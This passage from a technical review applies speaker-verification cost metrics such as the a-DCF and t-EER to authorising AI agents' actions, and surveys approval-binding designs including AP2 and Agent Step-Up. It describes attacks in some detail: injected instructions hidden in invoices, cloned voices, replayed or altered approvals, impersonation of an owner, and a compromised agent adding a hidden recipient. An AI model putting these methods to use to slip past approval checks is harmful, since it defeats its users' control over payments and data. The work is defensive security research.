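| S2 | 1.27% | 1.23% | 1.25% | 0.0268 | 0.0417 |

S1 is better than S2 at rejecting spoofs but worse at telling people apart. In the first set of parameters, accepting one more percentage point of spoofs counts five times as much as accepting one more percentage point of non-targets. In the second set the two count equally, and S2 scores better. S1 has a slightly better SASV-EER, which does not show that a bank with few attacks should choose S2.

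Both systems have higher scores in the second set, even though attacks are rarer there, because the normalisation divisor falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Before division, S1's cost drops from 0.0133 to 0.0116 and S2's from 0.0161 to 0.0083. Normalised costs can therefore be used to rank systems under one set of parameters, but not to compare a system's cost between sets.

### The t-EER

The a-DCF works for systems that output a single score, but somebody still has to choose the costs and priors. Kinnunen and colleagues concede that choosing them "can be difficult in practice, or feel arbitrary". Their tandem equal error rate (t-EER) requires no costs or priors, but it does require two separate scores, so it cannot replace the a-DCF for merged systems.

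A tandem has two thresholds, so its miss and false alarm rates can be equal at many points. If an evaluator makes the verifier lenient, the tandem accepts too many strangers and fakes. The evaluator can then tighten the countermeasure, which raises the miss rate and lowers the false alarm rate, until the two are equal. Repeating this search for every usable verifier threshold produces a path of equal-error points, and the error rate varies along it. The path ends where the verifier alone is so strict that it rejects a larger share of owners than the share of impostors it accepts. Adding a countermeasure can only increase rejections, so it can't make the two rates equal again.

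This path has the same weakness as the SASV-EER, since its false alarm rate pools non-targets and spoofs. But the paths for all possible mixes cross at one point, where the tandem accepts equal percentages of non-targets and spoofs. Their proportions in the test make no difference there. Kinnunen and colleagues call the error rate at this point the concurrent t-EER. In the notation of the t-DCF, the thresholds satisfy

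Pmiss(CM) + Pmiss(ASV) − Pmiss(CM) × Pmiss(ASV)
 = (1 − Pmiss(CM)) × Pfa(ASV)
 = Pfa(CM) × Pspoof(ASV)

The three lines show the shares of owners rejected, strangers accepted and fakes accepted. In the worked example for the t-DCF, these were 4.94%, 1.94% and 3%, so that tandem was stricter than it would be at the concurrent point, where all three rates are equal. To reach that point, an evaluator would have to loosen the verifier and readjust the countermeasure until the rates met somewhere between 2% and 5%.

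For a tandem built from the 2022 challenge's verifier and countermeasure, the concurrent t-EER was 2.28% at every share of spoofs. This stability follows from the definition. A more informative test is whether the measure ranks systems sensibly, and Kinnunen and colleagues offer some evidence from the four baseline countermeasures of the 2021 ASVspoof challenge:

| Countermeasure | EER of the countermeasure alone | Concurrent t-EER | Minimum t-DCF |
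|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 15.53% | 14.47% | 0.4930 |
| B2 | 19.97% | 18.42% | 0.5857 |
| B3 | 9.26% | 9.37% | 0.3445 |
| B4 | 8.66% | 10.34% | 0.4027 |

B4 looks best when evaluated alone, but B3 ranks first on both joint measures, the concurrent t-EER and the t-DCF. The two measures rank all four systems in the same order, which is encouraging, but four systems tested with one verifier are a small sample.

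### The price of leaving out costs

When a metric uses no costs or priors, researchers can compare results from tests with different proportions of target and impostor trials, and nobody can choose parameters that favour their own system. An error rate is also easier to understand than a normalised cost.

But a measure without priors ranks systems the same way for every operator, so it cannot show a reversal like that of S1 and S2. It also describes an operating point that few operators would choose. At a concurrent t-EER of 2.28%, the hypothetical bank that supplied the usual priors would reject 2,144 owners in every 100,000 attempts and accept 22 strangers and 114 fakes. The bank might want far fewer rejections or far fewer fakes, and the t-EER does not show how the tandem would perform at either setting.

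Using the t-EER doesn't remove costs from the comparison, either. Kinnunen and colleagues show that the t-DCF at the concurrent point equals the t-EER multiplied by (Cmiss × πtar + Cfa × πnon + Cspoof × πspoof). This multiplier is about 1.54 for the hypothetical bank. Ranking tandems by t-EER is therefore the same as ranking them by cost at the point where the three error rates are equal.

Like the minimum t-DCF and minimum a-DCF, the t-EER relies on thresholds that the evaluator finds using the correct answers. Kinnunen and colleagues acknowledge these limits and generally prefer measures with explicit costs. They recommend equal error rates for early work, such as discarding models that clearly cannot separate the classes.

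### Training for the a-DCF

Developers usually train a network to separate the classes and calculate its detection cost afterwards. Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification*, were the first to train directly for the a-DCF. Training proceeds by small adjustments. Each one usually changes no decisions, so the error count stays the same and can't show whether the adjustment helped. Kurnaz and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a smooth curve. A trial just on the wrong side of the threshold counts as slightly more than half an error, and one far on the wrong side counts as almost a whole error.

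They compared this with cross-entropy, the usual training objective, which penalises confident wrong answers. All the networks combined embeddings from the same verifier and countermeasure:

| Training objective | Minimum a-DCF on the ASVspoof 2019 test set |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.1445 |
| a-DCF, fixed threshold | 0.2352 |
| a-DCF and cross-entropy, fixed threshold | 0.1398 |
| a-DCF and cross-entropy, threshold updated during training | 0.1254 |

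Training for the a-DCF alone, with a fixed threshold, gave much worse results than not training for it. Kurnaz and colleagues explain that cross-entropy separates the classes, while the a-DCF accounts for the cost of decisions at the threshold, so training works best with both. They got a much lower cost from a simple formula with four adjustable numbers that combines the two detectors' scores. Training this formula for the a-DCF reduced the cost from 0.0508 to 0.0289.

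The priors used in training also affect how the system performs. When Kurnaz and colleagues set the non-target prior to zero, the resulting network had an SV-EER of 49.13%, close to guessing. With a spoof prior of zero instead, the SV-EER was 7.52%. Poorly chosen priors therefore do more harm in training for the a-DCF than in an evaluation, because training builds the asserted priors into the system.

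### Joint designs

A system that keeps two scores needs a good way of combining them. Averaging is popular, but it lets a strong result from one detector cancel a bad result from the other. Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*, set out the ideal rule for three kinds of attempt, which the 2020 work on the t-DCF had lacked. In an equivalent form, the system should accept if

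Cfa × πnon × e^(−Lasv) + Cspoof × πspoof × e^(−Lcm) < Cmiss × πtar

Lasv is the log-likelihood ratio for the owner against another person, and Lcm is the log-likelihood ratio for the owner against a fake. Suppose that all costs are 1, and that half of all attempts come from the owner, a quarter from strangers and a quarter from fakes. A very good clone might have an Lasv of 8 and an Lcm of −4. The left side of the rule is then about 13.7 and the right side is 0.5, so the system should reject, even though the average of the two ratios is 2, which looks like moderate evidence for accepting.

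The rule is ideal only if the scores are true log-likelihood ratios. The combined score also depends on the costs and priors, so an operator who changes them must recalculate that score as well as move the threshold.

In 2025 Kurnaz and colleagues used a version of this rule to train the scoring stages of both detectors together, with an objective that included the a-DCF. They compared the result with a similar combination of separately developed detectors on the ASVspoof 5 data:

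| | Minimum a-DCF | Actual a-DCF | SV-EER | SPF-EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors | 0.251 | 0.251 | 4.2% | 11.9% |
| Joint training | 0.196 | 0.210 | 8.0% | 7.6% |

Joint training lowered the cost, and most of the reduction remained when the researchers chose the threshold on development data. But the system became nearly twice as bad at telling people apart. Kurnaz and colleagues attribute this to their parameters, which weighted accepted spoofs twice as heavily as accepted non-targets. An operator more worried about family members than about cloned voices might prefer the separate detectors. The choice of countermeasure affected the cost more than joint training did. With the same speaker model, replacing an older countermeasure with one pretrained on far more speech cut the cost from 0.449 to 0.196.

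Asali and colleagues combine the detectors at an earlier stage. Their countermeasure produces a number between 0 and 1, and the system multiplies the speaker embedding by it, so a value near 0 for a suspected fake nearly erases the evidence about the speaker. On ASVspoof 2019 data, the system had an SASV-EER of 1.22% and a minimum a-DCF of 0.0304. They trained it with cross-entropy alone, so a system can evidently reach a low a-DCF without being trained to minimise it.

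### Three-class designs

When a system merges its checks into one score, that score does not show why a voice was rejected. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* describes a single network with three outputs, for target, non-target and spoof. The system corrects each output for how common that class was in training. It then weights the non-target and spoof evidence by their asserted priors, adds them, and compares the total with the target evidence to produce one log-likelihood ratio. The a-DCF applies to that final score, but an engineer can still check the three outputs to see whether the system classified the voice as non-target or spoof.

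The researchers compared the design with two other integrated systems, using two kinds of network for each. On ASVspoof 5 the design was no better, with costs of 0.5961 and 0.6029 against 0.5788 to 0.6025 for the others. On SpoofCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech and synthetic imitations, it reached 0.1295 and 0.1423 against 0.2384 to 0.3290. Asali and colleagues report a still lower 0.0775 on SpoofCeleb, perhaps partly because they used a countermeasure already trained on that collection. The ASVspoof 5 results can't be compared with the 0.196 from joint training, which was calculated with different costs and priors.

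An operator can also change the priors in the three-class design without retraining the system. When the researchers lowered the spoof prior in the evaluation from 5% to 0.5%, matching the system's priors to the new value reduced its cost from 0.9246 to 0.8564. This improvement is of little practical use, because a cost of 0.8564 is still close to that of a system that ignores its input. At higher spoof priors, the update made almost no difference.

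### The metrics compared

In the table, "test mix" means the proportions of target, non-target and spoof trials. All measures that include spoofs also depend on which attacks the test contains.

| Measure | Scores needed | Kinds of attempt | States costs and priors | Depends on test mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's cost function | One | Target, non-target | Yes | No |
| Countermeasure EER | One | Human, spoof | No | No |
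| SV-EER | One | Target, non-target | No | No |
| SPF-EER | One | Target, spoof | No | No |
| SASV-EER | One | All three | No | Yes |
| t-DCF | Two | All three | Yes | No |
| a-DCF | One | All three | Yes | No |
| Concurrent t-EER | Two | All three | No | No |

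## The case for scoring authorisation like a speaker verification trial

An agent's safeguard has much the same job as a bank's voice check. It should let the right person's requests through and stop everyone else's. It will sometimes make both kinds of error, and some errors will do far more harm than others. Detection cost functions were designed for this kind of problem. They use stated costs and priors to produce one expected cost for the whole safeguard. Speech researchers have used that joint cost to show that the detector that performs best alone is not always the best one to install, and an agent with several checks could easily have the same problem.

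Kinnunen and colleagues offer the t-EER for use outside biometrics too, and Shim and colleagues say that the a-DCF could be applied to "entirely different problems". The evidence for these wider uses is thin. Kinnunen and colleagues ran the t-EER on simulated scores that belong to no particular application, which shows that it can be calculated outside biometrics but not that the result would be informative. Shim and colleagues tested only speech systems. Nobody appears to have published work applying either metric, or a close relative, to the authorisation of an agent's actions, so the mapping and the action-dependent formula below are illustrations.

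### Requests as trials

A speech trial is a pair of voice samples. The equivalent for an agent would be one requested action together with all the evidence about who requested it, such as the audio, the login and the document in which the instruction appeared. The evaluator knows the truth and gives each request a label:

| Speech trial | Agent request | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A genuine request from the principal | The owner asks the agent to pay a plumber £200 |
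| Non-target | An undisguised request from someone else | A visitor asks for the payment in her own voice |
| Spoof | A forged request | A cloned voice asks for the payment, or an invoice contains a hidden instruction to make it |

An injected instruction fits the third class if the three classes describe requests, because it passes off somebody else's wish as the principal's, as a cloned voice does. If the classes describe voices, it fits none of them, because there may be no voice to examine.

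A safeguard might stop nearly all cloned voices but hardly any injected instructions, and pooling the two could hide that serious weakness. Shim and colleagues' general formula allows any number of classes, each with its own prior and cost, so an evaluator can treat each kind of forgery as a separate class.

The a-DCF suits agents better than the two tandem metrics do because it needs only the final score. An agent that takes spoken requests may need a speaker verifier, a countermeasure and an injection detector, but Kinnunen and colleagues left the tandem evaluation of more than two systems to future work, except where some of them can be merged into a single score. If a safeguard outputs only yes or no, an evaluator can still calculate its actual cost from its error rates, although there is no threshold to adjust.

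The test set should include the same action in every class. Otherwise a safeguard could score well simply by flagging payments and passing calendar entries. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, built such a test, AuthorizationPairs, for the automated reviewers that approve or block agents' actions. In each of its 50 scenarios, the requested operation stays the same and only the evidence of permission changes, across two lawful and two forbidden contexts. For example, a refund might be lawful under an active delegation and forbidden after the delegation is withdrawn. A reviewer that always approves or always refuses therefore gets half the cases wrong.

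AuthorizationPairs also shows that authorisation is harder to label than speech. A researcher who records speakers knows who they are, but whether a person has authorised something can be a matter of interpretation. Three security experts labelled the 200 contexts independently, agreed on 186, and settled the other 14 by discussion. This is good agreement, but if a safeguard's true error rate is well below 1%, a few doubtful labels could outnumber its mistakes.

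### A cost that depends on the action

Speech researchers usually fix one set of costs for a whole test. That makes sense for a bank where passing the voice check always opens the same account, but an agent may add a calendar entry in one minute and empty a savings account in the next. For an action *a*, the a-DCF could become

cost(*a*) = Cmiss × πgen × Pmiss
 + Cother(*a*) × πother × Pother
 + Cforged(*a*) × πforged × Pforged

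Here πgen, πother and πforged are the asserted priors for genuine requests, undisguised requests from other people and forged requests. Pmiss is the share of genuine requests that the safeguard refuses, and Pother and Pforged are the shares of the other two kinds that it lets through. All three rates depend on the threshold, which can differ from action to action. An evaluator would score the whole agent by averaging the costs across actions, weighting each action by how often people request it.

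Shim and colleagues allow two false alarm costs, and note that a mistake caused by an unintentional impostor may matter less than one caused by a fraudster. With an agent the difference could be large, because a visitor who triggers a payment by accident will probably help reverse it. The cost of a refusal can also vary, since a blocked mortgage payment is worse than a blocked song request, but treating it as constant keeps the example simple.

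Suppose that refusing a genuine request costs 1, that 0.1% of requests are forged and that all the others are genuine. The safeguard expresses its evidence as a likelihood ratio for a genuine request against a forged one. Executing the request has the lower expected cost when

likelihood ratio > (Cforged(*a*) × πforged) ÷ (Cmiss × πgen)

| Cost of executing a forged request | Likelihood ratio needed | What the agent should do |
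|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 0.01 | Act unless the evidence is at least 100 times more probable for a forgery |
| 1,000 | About 1 | Act if the evidence favours a genuine request at all |
| 10,000 | About 10 | Act only if the evidence is more than ten times as probable for a genuine request |

The last row can be checked directly. Genuine requests outnumber forged ones by 999 to 1 before the agent looks at any evidence, and a likelihood ratio of 10 raises this to 9,990 to 1, so about one such request in 10,000 is forged. If executing a forged request has a cost of 10,000, executing these requests loses about 1 on average, the same as the cost of refusing a genuine one.

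The figure in the first row is low because nearly all requests are genuine. Even evidence that points fairly strongly to a forgery usually comes from a real request, perhaps from an owner with a cold. If the action is easy to put right, refusing all those owners would do more harm than accepting the occasional forgery.

### When to ask for stronger proof

So far the agent can only act or refuse, but it could also ask the principal to confirm the request on a phone. Suppose that the evidence for a request has a likelihood ratio of 2, that the confirmation step passes 99% of genuine requests and 1% of forged ones, and that the interruption costs 0.1. The expected costs are:

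| Response | Action costing 10 if forged | Action costing 10,000 if forged |
|---|---|---|
| Execute at once | 0.005 | 5.0 |
| Refuse | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ask for confirmation | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The agent should execute the low-stakes action without asking and ask about the high-stakes one. For the low-stakes action, the loss from asking is about 20 times the loss from going ahead. Asking would be a mistake even if the interruption did no harm, because the confirmation step would reject 1% of genuine requests, and that loss is larger than the one it would prevent. The agent should ask only when the answer could change what it ought to do, which is a principled response to the worry that people who receive too many approval requests stop reading them.

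Some researchers on agent security have reached similar ideas. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives an agent a budget of measurable risk for each task. The paper also suggests that an agent could ask the user to confirm any step that breaks the policy. But the budget limits tool calls, changes to data and the amount of text processed, and each limit defaults to the 95th percentile of past harmless runs. These limits help detect unusual tasks, but they don't measure how expensive a mistake would be. A single transfer of someone's life savings could stay within all of them, unless the user's request had set a limit on the amount.

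These thresholds only work if the likelihood ratios are accurate. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, warn that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, and that a detector can rank attacks correctly on average but still score many of them below the threshold an operator would use. If a safeguard reports a likelihood ratio of 10 when the true value is 1, the expected loss from executing the 10,000-unit action is about 10 instead of 1. Akinrele and Gowda also raise the possibility of sending uncertain cases to a more expensive model or a human reviewer, which would be another way to obtain stronger proof.

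### What tests of agents report at present

Nobody yet seems to score the relevant checks together. In *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of the security of agents that take in sound, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that acoustic robustness, privacy and tool use typically each have their own benchmarks. They add that controls on agents' actions rarely take into account who was speaking or what that person may authorise.

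The usual measures also leave out costs and priors. Du and colleagues report the attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's aim) and the share of tasks the agent completes. On the hardest of their four benchmarks, RATION cut the average attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5% without reducing the share of tasks completed. Whether 16.5% is tolerable depends on what the attacks would do and how often they would occur, which neither figure measures. Du and colleagues also assume that the user's request is trustworthy, so their tests have no equivalent of the visitor or the cloned voice. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) measures how often agents exceed the authority they were given, and it too reports a rate.

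AuthorizationPairs comes closest to a speaker verification test, because Jing and colleagues count wrong approvals and wrong denials separately. One of their comparisons shows why both counts are necessary. The same model reviewed requests in two output formats and let through none of the 80 forbidden operations in either, so the formats would look equally good if only prevented attacks were counted. But it completed 71 of the 80 lawful operations in one format and only 10 in the other, where most of its answers were unusable and the system blocked the operation by default.

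Jing and colleagues don't state how heavily to weight each kind of error or how common forbidden requests are, but their results are detailed enough for a reader to add these values. In a second part of the test, reviewers judged 767 lawful and 448 forbidden requests taken from published access-control examples. The best reviewer wrongly approved one request and wrongly denied ten. Requiring a second reviewer's approval as well prevented the wrong approval but blocked another 171 lawful requests. The share of lawful requests refused rose from 1.3% to 23.6%, and the share of forbidden requests approved fell from 0.2% to zero.

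If 0.1% of requests in real use were forbidden, the second reviewer would be worth having only if a wrong approval were about 100,000 times as harmful as a wrong denial. That ratio would fall to about 900 if 10% were forbidden. These estimates are rough because the entire benefit depends on a single wrong approval. An operator can still use them to decide when a second reviewer is worthwhile, and they suggest that it should see only the most dangerous actions.

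### When forged requests are rare

Most of what an agent reads is presumably harmless, which lowers any detector's precision, the share of blocked inputs that really are attacks. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) calculated how precision falls as attacks become rarer. Their best detector's precision was 0.893 with 90 benign inputs for every 10 injections, 0.431 at 99 to 1, and 0.070 at 999 to 1. At the last ratio, 93% of the inputs it blocked would be harmless.

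The detector itself does not change. A detector that catches 99% of injections and wrongly blocks 1.32% of benign inputs, which is close to what Shire and Kim measured on ordinary text, would give these results for every 100,000 inputs:

| Benign inputs to injections | Injections caught | Benign inputs wrongly blocked | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 9,900 of 10,000 | 1,188 | 0.893 | 98.7% |
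| 99:1 | 990 of 1,000 | 1,307 | 0.431 | 98.7% |
| 999:1 | 99 of 100 | 1,319 | 0.070 | 98.7% |

The number of injections falls a hundredfold while the number of wrongly blocked inputs barely changes, so wrong blocks come to far outnumber caught injections. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, does not reflect this. It stays at 98.7% throughout, and with 999 legitimate inputs for every injection, a detector that never blocked anything would score higher, at 99.9%.

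Critics could take this as a reason to doubt all such scores, particularly as researchers often test detectors on sets where attacks are common. In Shire and Kim's main test set, 53% of the inputs are injections. *ADR* (2026), which describes an attack detector for companies that use agents, reports precision on a public set in which 38 of the 93 tasks (41%) are malicious. Precision on a set like that is a poor guide to precision in a mailbox where one message in 1,000 is an attack.

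A cost function handles this better because the evaluator must state a prior, which readers can replace with their own. It also shows that low precision is not always a reason to remove a detector. Suppose each input is a request, one in 1,000 is an injection, and wrongly blocking a request costs 1. If a successful injection costs 10, the expected cost per input is 0.010 without the detector and 0.013 with it, so the operator should leave it out. If a successful injection costs 10,000, the detector cuts the expected cost from 10 to about 0.11, although its precision is 7% in both cases. The detector breaks even when a successful injection costs about 13.

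That break-even point is probably too low for most agents. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful when it gets past the detector, but the agent may ignore the instruction. If it obeyed only one injected instruction in ten, the break-even cost would rise to about 130. (The t-DCF likewise allows for fakes that would not fool the verifier.)

The detector also makes more mistakes on some kinds of harmless text. When Shire and Kim gave it benign prompts about security and related topics from public collections, it wrongly blocked 31% of them. They chose those prompts to provoke mistakes, so few operators would see a rate that high. For a firm whose staff wrote such prompts all day, the break-even cost would be about 320 even if the agent obeyed every injection. An evaluator therefore needs benign requests that resemble the operator's own, as well as a realistic prior.

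### When attackers choose their moment

A harder objection is that no single prior can describe how often criminals will attack. The frequency of attacks depends on the bank's security, unlike the frequency of colds among callers. Criminals can wait until an agent gains access to a bank account, attack a thousand customers on the same afternoon, or switch to whichever action has the weakest check.

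This is a good objection to treating the prior as a measured fact, but for Kinnunen and colleagues an asserted prior only expresses the evaluator's uncertainty about future use. An evaluator who is very uncertain can report the cost over a range of priors. For the same detector, with a successful injection costing 1,000 and an agent that obeys every injection it receives, the expected costs are:

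| Share of inputs that are injections | No detector | With the detector | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.014 | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.023 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 100 | 1.01 | 0.90 |

The detector is the best of the three options when injections make up between about 0.0013% and 9% of inputs. The top of that range is nearly 7,000 times the bottom, so an operator can make a sound decision while knowing very little about the true rate. If a wave of attacks pushed the share above 9%, the operator would have reason to suspend the action altogether.

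Attackers can also choose whether to attack, so attacks may be rare because a check is in place, and an operator who removed it might soon see more of them. The prior used to decide whether to remove the check should therefore be the attack rate expected without it, which can be much higher than the current rate. With the prior fixed at the current rate, the formula may favour removing the check because it mostly inconveniences honest people.

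The most cautious approach is to report the highest expected cost over all possible priors. For a fixed threshold, the expected cost changes linearly as forged requests replace genuine ones, so it is highest either when nobody attacks and the cost comes entirely from refusing genuine requests, or when every request is an attack. Kinnunen and colleagues show that, for a tandem at the concurrent t-EER, where all three error rates are equal, the expected cost cannot exceed that error rate multiplied by the largest of the three costs, whatever the priors. The tandem they built from the 2022 challenge's detectors had a t-EER of 2.28%, so with a largest cost of 10 the expected cost is at most 0.228.

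This guarantee is useful when a forged request has a low cost and almost worthless when it has a high one. If the cost is 10,000, the same tandem's limit is 228, whereas refusing everything never has a cost above 1. A safeguard could bring the worst case for such an action down to 0.1 by letting through no more than one forged request in 100,000 while refusing at most 10% of genuine ones. A tester would need about 300,000 independent forged requests, all refused, to demonstrate that rate of forgeries let through with 95% confidence, and the result would hold only for attacks like those tested. Restricting the worst case to a plausible range of priors relaxes this requirement, but for actions with the highest forgery costs, an error rate counted from trials may never be convincing enough on its own.

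## The case for binding approval to the exact action

For a transfer of somebody's life savings, a bank can ask for a digital signature. Unlike a voice check, which estimates how likely it is that the owner is speaking, a signature is either valid or invalid, and in practice nobody can produce a valid one without the private key. Someone who has recorded a hundred of the owner's requests can clone her voice, but can't use a hundred of her signatures to forge another.

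Supporters of approval binding want the principal to sign a description of one exact action. NIST's ban on voice comparison gives them some support, although it applies to logging in to government services, not to approving individual payments.

### What a signed delegation proves

A signature can also cover a whole task. South and colleagues extend OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "sign in with" buttons, so that an agent carries three tokens that a service can verify:

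- The ID token identifies the user. Identity providers already issue it when somebody logs in.
- The agent-ID token describes the agent, from a unique identifier to its known limitations.
- The delegation token authorises the agent to act for the user, who signs it. It refers to the other two tokens and can state an expiry time and limits on what the agent may do.

A service that trusts the identity provider can check whether it is dealing with an agent, who the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed. These checks don't show whether that person wants this particular purchase.

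*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) formalises this gap between delegation and authorisation, and adds another between authorisation and execution. Even a valid approval for one payment doesn't prove that the agent's software made that payment.

### One payment from basket to receipt

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in 2025, asks for a signature on the purchase itself. Work on the standard continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. An example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a pair of gold trainers costing $199. If the buyer is present, the purchase goes like this:

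1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant returns a signed checkout listing the shoes, the price and the terms.
2. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate is for the merchant. The payment mandate, for the companies that handle the money, names the payee, the amount and the card.
3. A "trusted surface", such as a separate part of the app, shows the mandates to the buyer, authenticates her (perhaps by fingerprint) and signs them once she consents.
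4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds her card details, which verifies it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends this token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, who compares the mandate with the current basket.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to the same checkout.
7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

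Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. If somebody raises the price to $299 after the buyer has approved, the hashes no longer match and the merchant must refuse. UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol that AP2 works with, also requires the checkout mandate to include the merchant's own signature, so the signature on the mandate covers the merchant's signature too. Each receipt contains a hash of the mandate it answers, which gives the parties a record to compare in a dispute.

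The official specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the agent as a potential attacker. It therefore bars language models from running the trusted surface and requires deterministic code for every check. AP2's *Agent Authorization* lets the agent's provider run the trusted surface, but the provider must keep its signing key where the agent cannot use it.

The records for the $199 shoes come from AP2's other mode, in which the buyer is no longer present when the purchase is made. Before leaving, she signs an "open" mandate for one pair of those shoes, from that merchant, for at most $200, within the next hour. When the agent finds the shoes, it signs a "closed" mandate with its own key. The companies that receive the mandates check that the buyer's mandate names this key and that the purchase meets every condition. They treat any condition they do not recognise as failed.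 Her approval therefore covers a small set of possible purchases instead of exactly one.

### Preventing replay

A copied signature is still valid. An attacker who intercepts a genuine approval for $199 could submit it again, and the merchant would find nothing wrong with the signature.

The usual defence is to make each approval unique and let it work only once. The closed mandates for the shoes contain the time, the intended recipient and a nonce, a random number used only once. A recipient that stores old nonces can reject the second copy. Naming the recipient prevents anyone from presenting the merchant's copy elsewhere, and an expiry time limits how long a stolen approval is useful. The system has to check a nonce and mark it as used in a single step, or two copies arriving together could both pass.

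Open mandates are harder to protect because some are meant to be used repeatedly. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. But that rule applies to the shopping agent, which the specification treats as untrusted, so another party has to keep count. AP2's budget condition requires a running total of earlier payments. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill tested Google's reference code in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) and found that it relies on the developer to store that total. When the total was not stored, two payments that were each under the budget both went through.

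### When the approved action changes

Kodathala and colleagues base their proposal on the second factor in online banking. European payment rules require the code that a payer enters to be linked to the amount and the payee, so that changing either makes the code invalid. The researchers propose that a compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and that the approval must be tied to the exact action that runs. They call the second condition effect binding.

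Their own system, Agent Step-Up (ASU), works through a gateway on a separate computer. The gateway turns the agent's request into a standard description that includes every argument, or value the agent passes to a tool, such as a payee or an amount. It hashes the description, and the user's phone signs a message containing that hash, a nonce and an identifier for the approval. The gateway then carries out the request from its own stored copy. If the agent comes back with different arguments, the gateway rejects them.

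Many tools for building agents lack this protection. Of the eight approval mechanisms in which Kodathala and colleagues could measure binding, three passed, one passed in part, and four let somebody change the action after approval. LangGraph and Agno, for example, execute whatever arguments the saved session contains when it resumes. In five mechanisms, restoring an earlier saved state made the action execute twice on one approval. Adithyan Arun Kumar's *Loopjacking* (2026) had reported the Agno problem in versions up to 3.0.9, and Kodathala and colleagues reproduced it in 3.1.3, the latest version they tested.

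They also describe two papers from 2026 on coding agents. Yang Wang's *Approval Laundering* catalogues mismatches between approval and execution in one product, and finds that a token held by an intermediary prevents some of them but not those involving arguments. Xiaoqi Weng's *What You Approve Is What Executes* defines the requirement stated in its title, but assumes a trusted path between the user and the system without building one.

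In scripted tests, Kodathala and colleagues tried four attacks that begin after the user gives approval: changing the arguments, replaying the approval, using a standing permission for a new recipient, and redirecting a file link. All four succeeded every time against an approval that covered a whole session, and none succeeded against ASU. A one-time code did not stop changed arguments or a redirected link, because the code contains no information about the action it unlocks.

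### When the description is false

Binding does not help a user who approves the wrong action because the agent misdescribed it. In one test case, a user asks for a report to go to her boss, and a compromised agent adds a hidden copy to an attacker's address. The agent's description mentions only the boss. With trusted rendering, the gateway writes the approval card from the request, so the card lists both recipients. The gateway also puts the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. Kodathala and colleagues showed both versions to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the request when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the card.

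Some existing designs don't show users exactly what they are approving. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool request input from the user through a form. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical forms, and both went through after the user accepted. AP2's constraint checks rejected all the binding attacks that Kodathala and colleagues ran. However, its sample approval card shows a name that the merchant chooses, while the signature covers the merchant's identifier, so two different payees could look the same to the buyer.

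The larger tests compared the agent's description with the trusted card. The first two rows below use simulated approvers and 609 pairs of user tasks and injected instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. The last two rows pool results from the 15 language models.

| Measure | Agent's description | Trusted card |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed if the approver compares the request with the task | 54% | 3% |
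| Attacks that succeed if the approver believes the agent's text | 54% | 54% |
| Attacks that language models refuse | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless requests that language models refuse | 0% | 16% |

Removing the agent's explanation from the card cut the figure in the second row from 54% to 5%, which suggests leaving the explanation out. The 16% in the last row probably overstates how often approvers would refuse harmless requests. The test messages contained placeholder text in place of real content, and the approvers cited it in 88 of those 103 refusals. Without those 88, the figure would be about 2%. None of the approvers were people, and people may approve a truthful card without understanding it.

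Using a separate phone made no measurable difference. A trusted card on the agent's own computer gave the same result as ASU in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed because of standing permissions. But no experiment tampered with that computer's display, which is the attack a separate phone would resist. The phone also produces a signature that outsiders can verify, which the card did not.

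### Signing each message

Approval binding adds a step for the user, so an operator will want to reserve it for consequential actions. A lighter measure is to sign every message a person sends to the agent. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that identifies the sender by signature and then checks what that person may do.

Each user shares a secret key with the gateway. The user's software applies the key to the user's identity, the session, a hash of the message, a nonce and the time. The gateway rejects messages that are more than 300 seconds old or that reuse a nonce. Every tool call must refer to the latest verified message, and the gateway checks the call against the permissions of that message's sender. If a stranger writes "the owner has approved this", the gateway still applies the stranger's own permissions.

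To find out what this adds, Kodathala reconstructed nine incidents from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks attacking live agents. He compared three sets of rules:

| Design | Incidents blocked |
|---|---|
| Sender identity and a policy on actions and their arguments | 9 of 9 |
| Policy on arguments only | 4 of 9 |
| Delegation tokens only | 0 of 9 |

In the five incidents that the argument policy missed, somebody posed as the owner and asked for an action that the owner was allowed to request. A policy that checks only the action must either allow or forbid it for everyone. The comparison supports the narrow claim that an action policy cannot stop impersonation without information about who is asking. It is weak evidence about rival products, because Kodathala wrote simplified versions of their rules. As he notes, delegation tokens are meant to work alongside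 a policy, so their score of zero is unsurprising.

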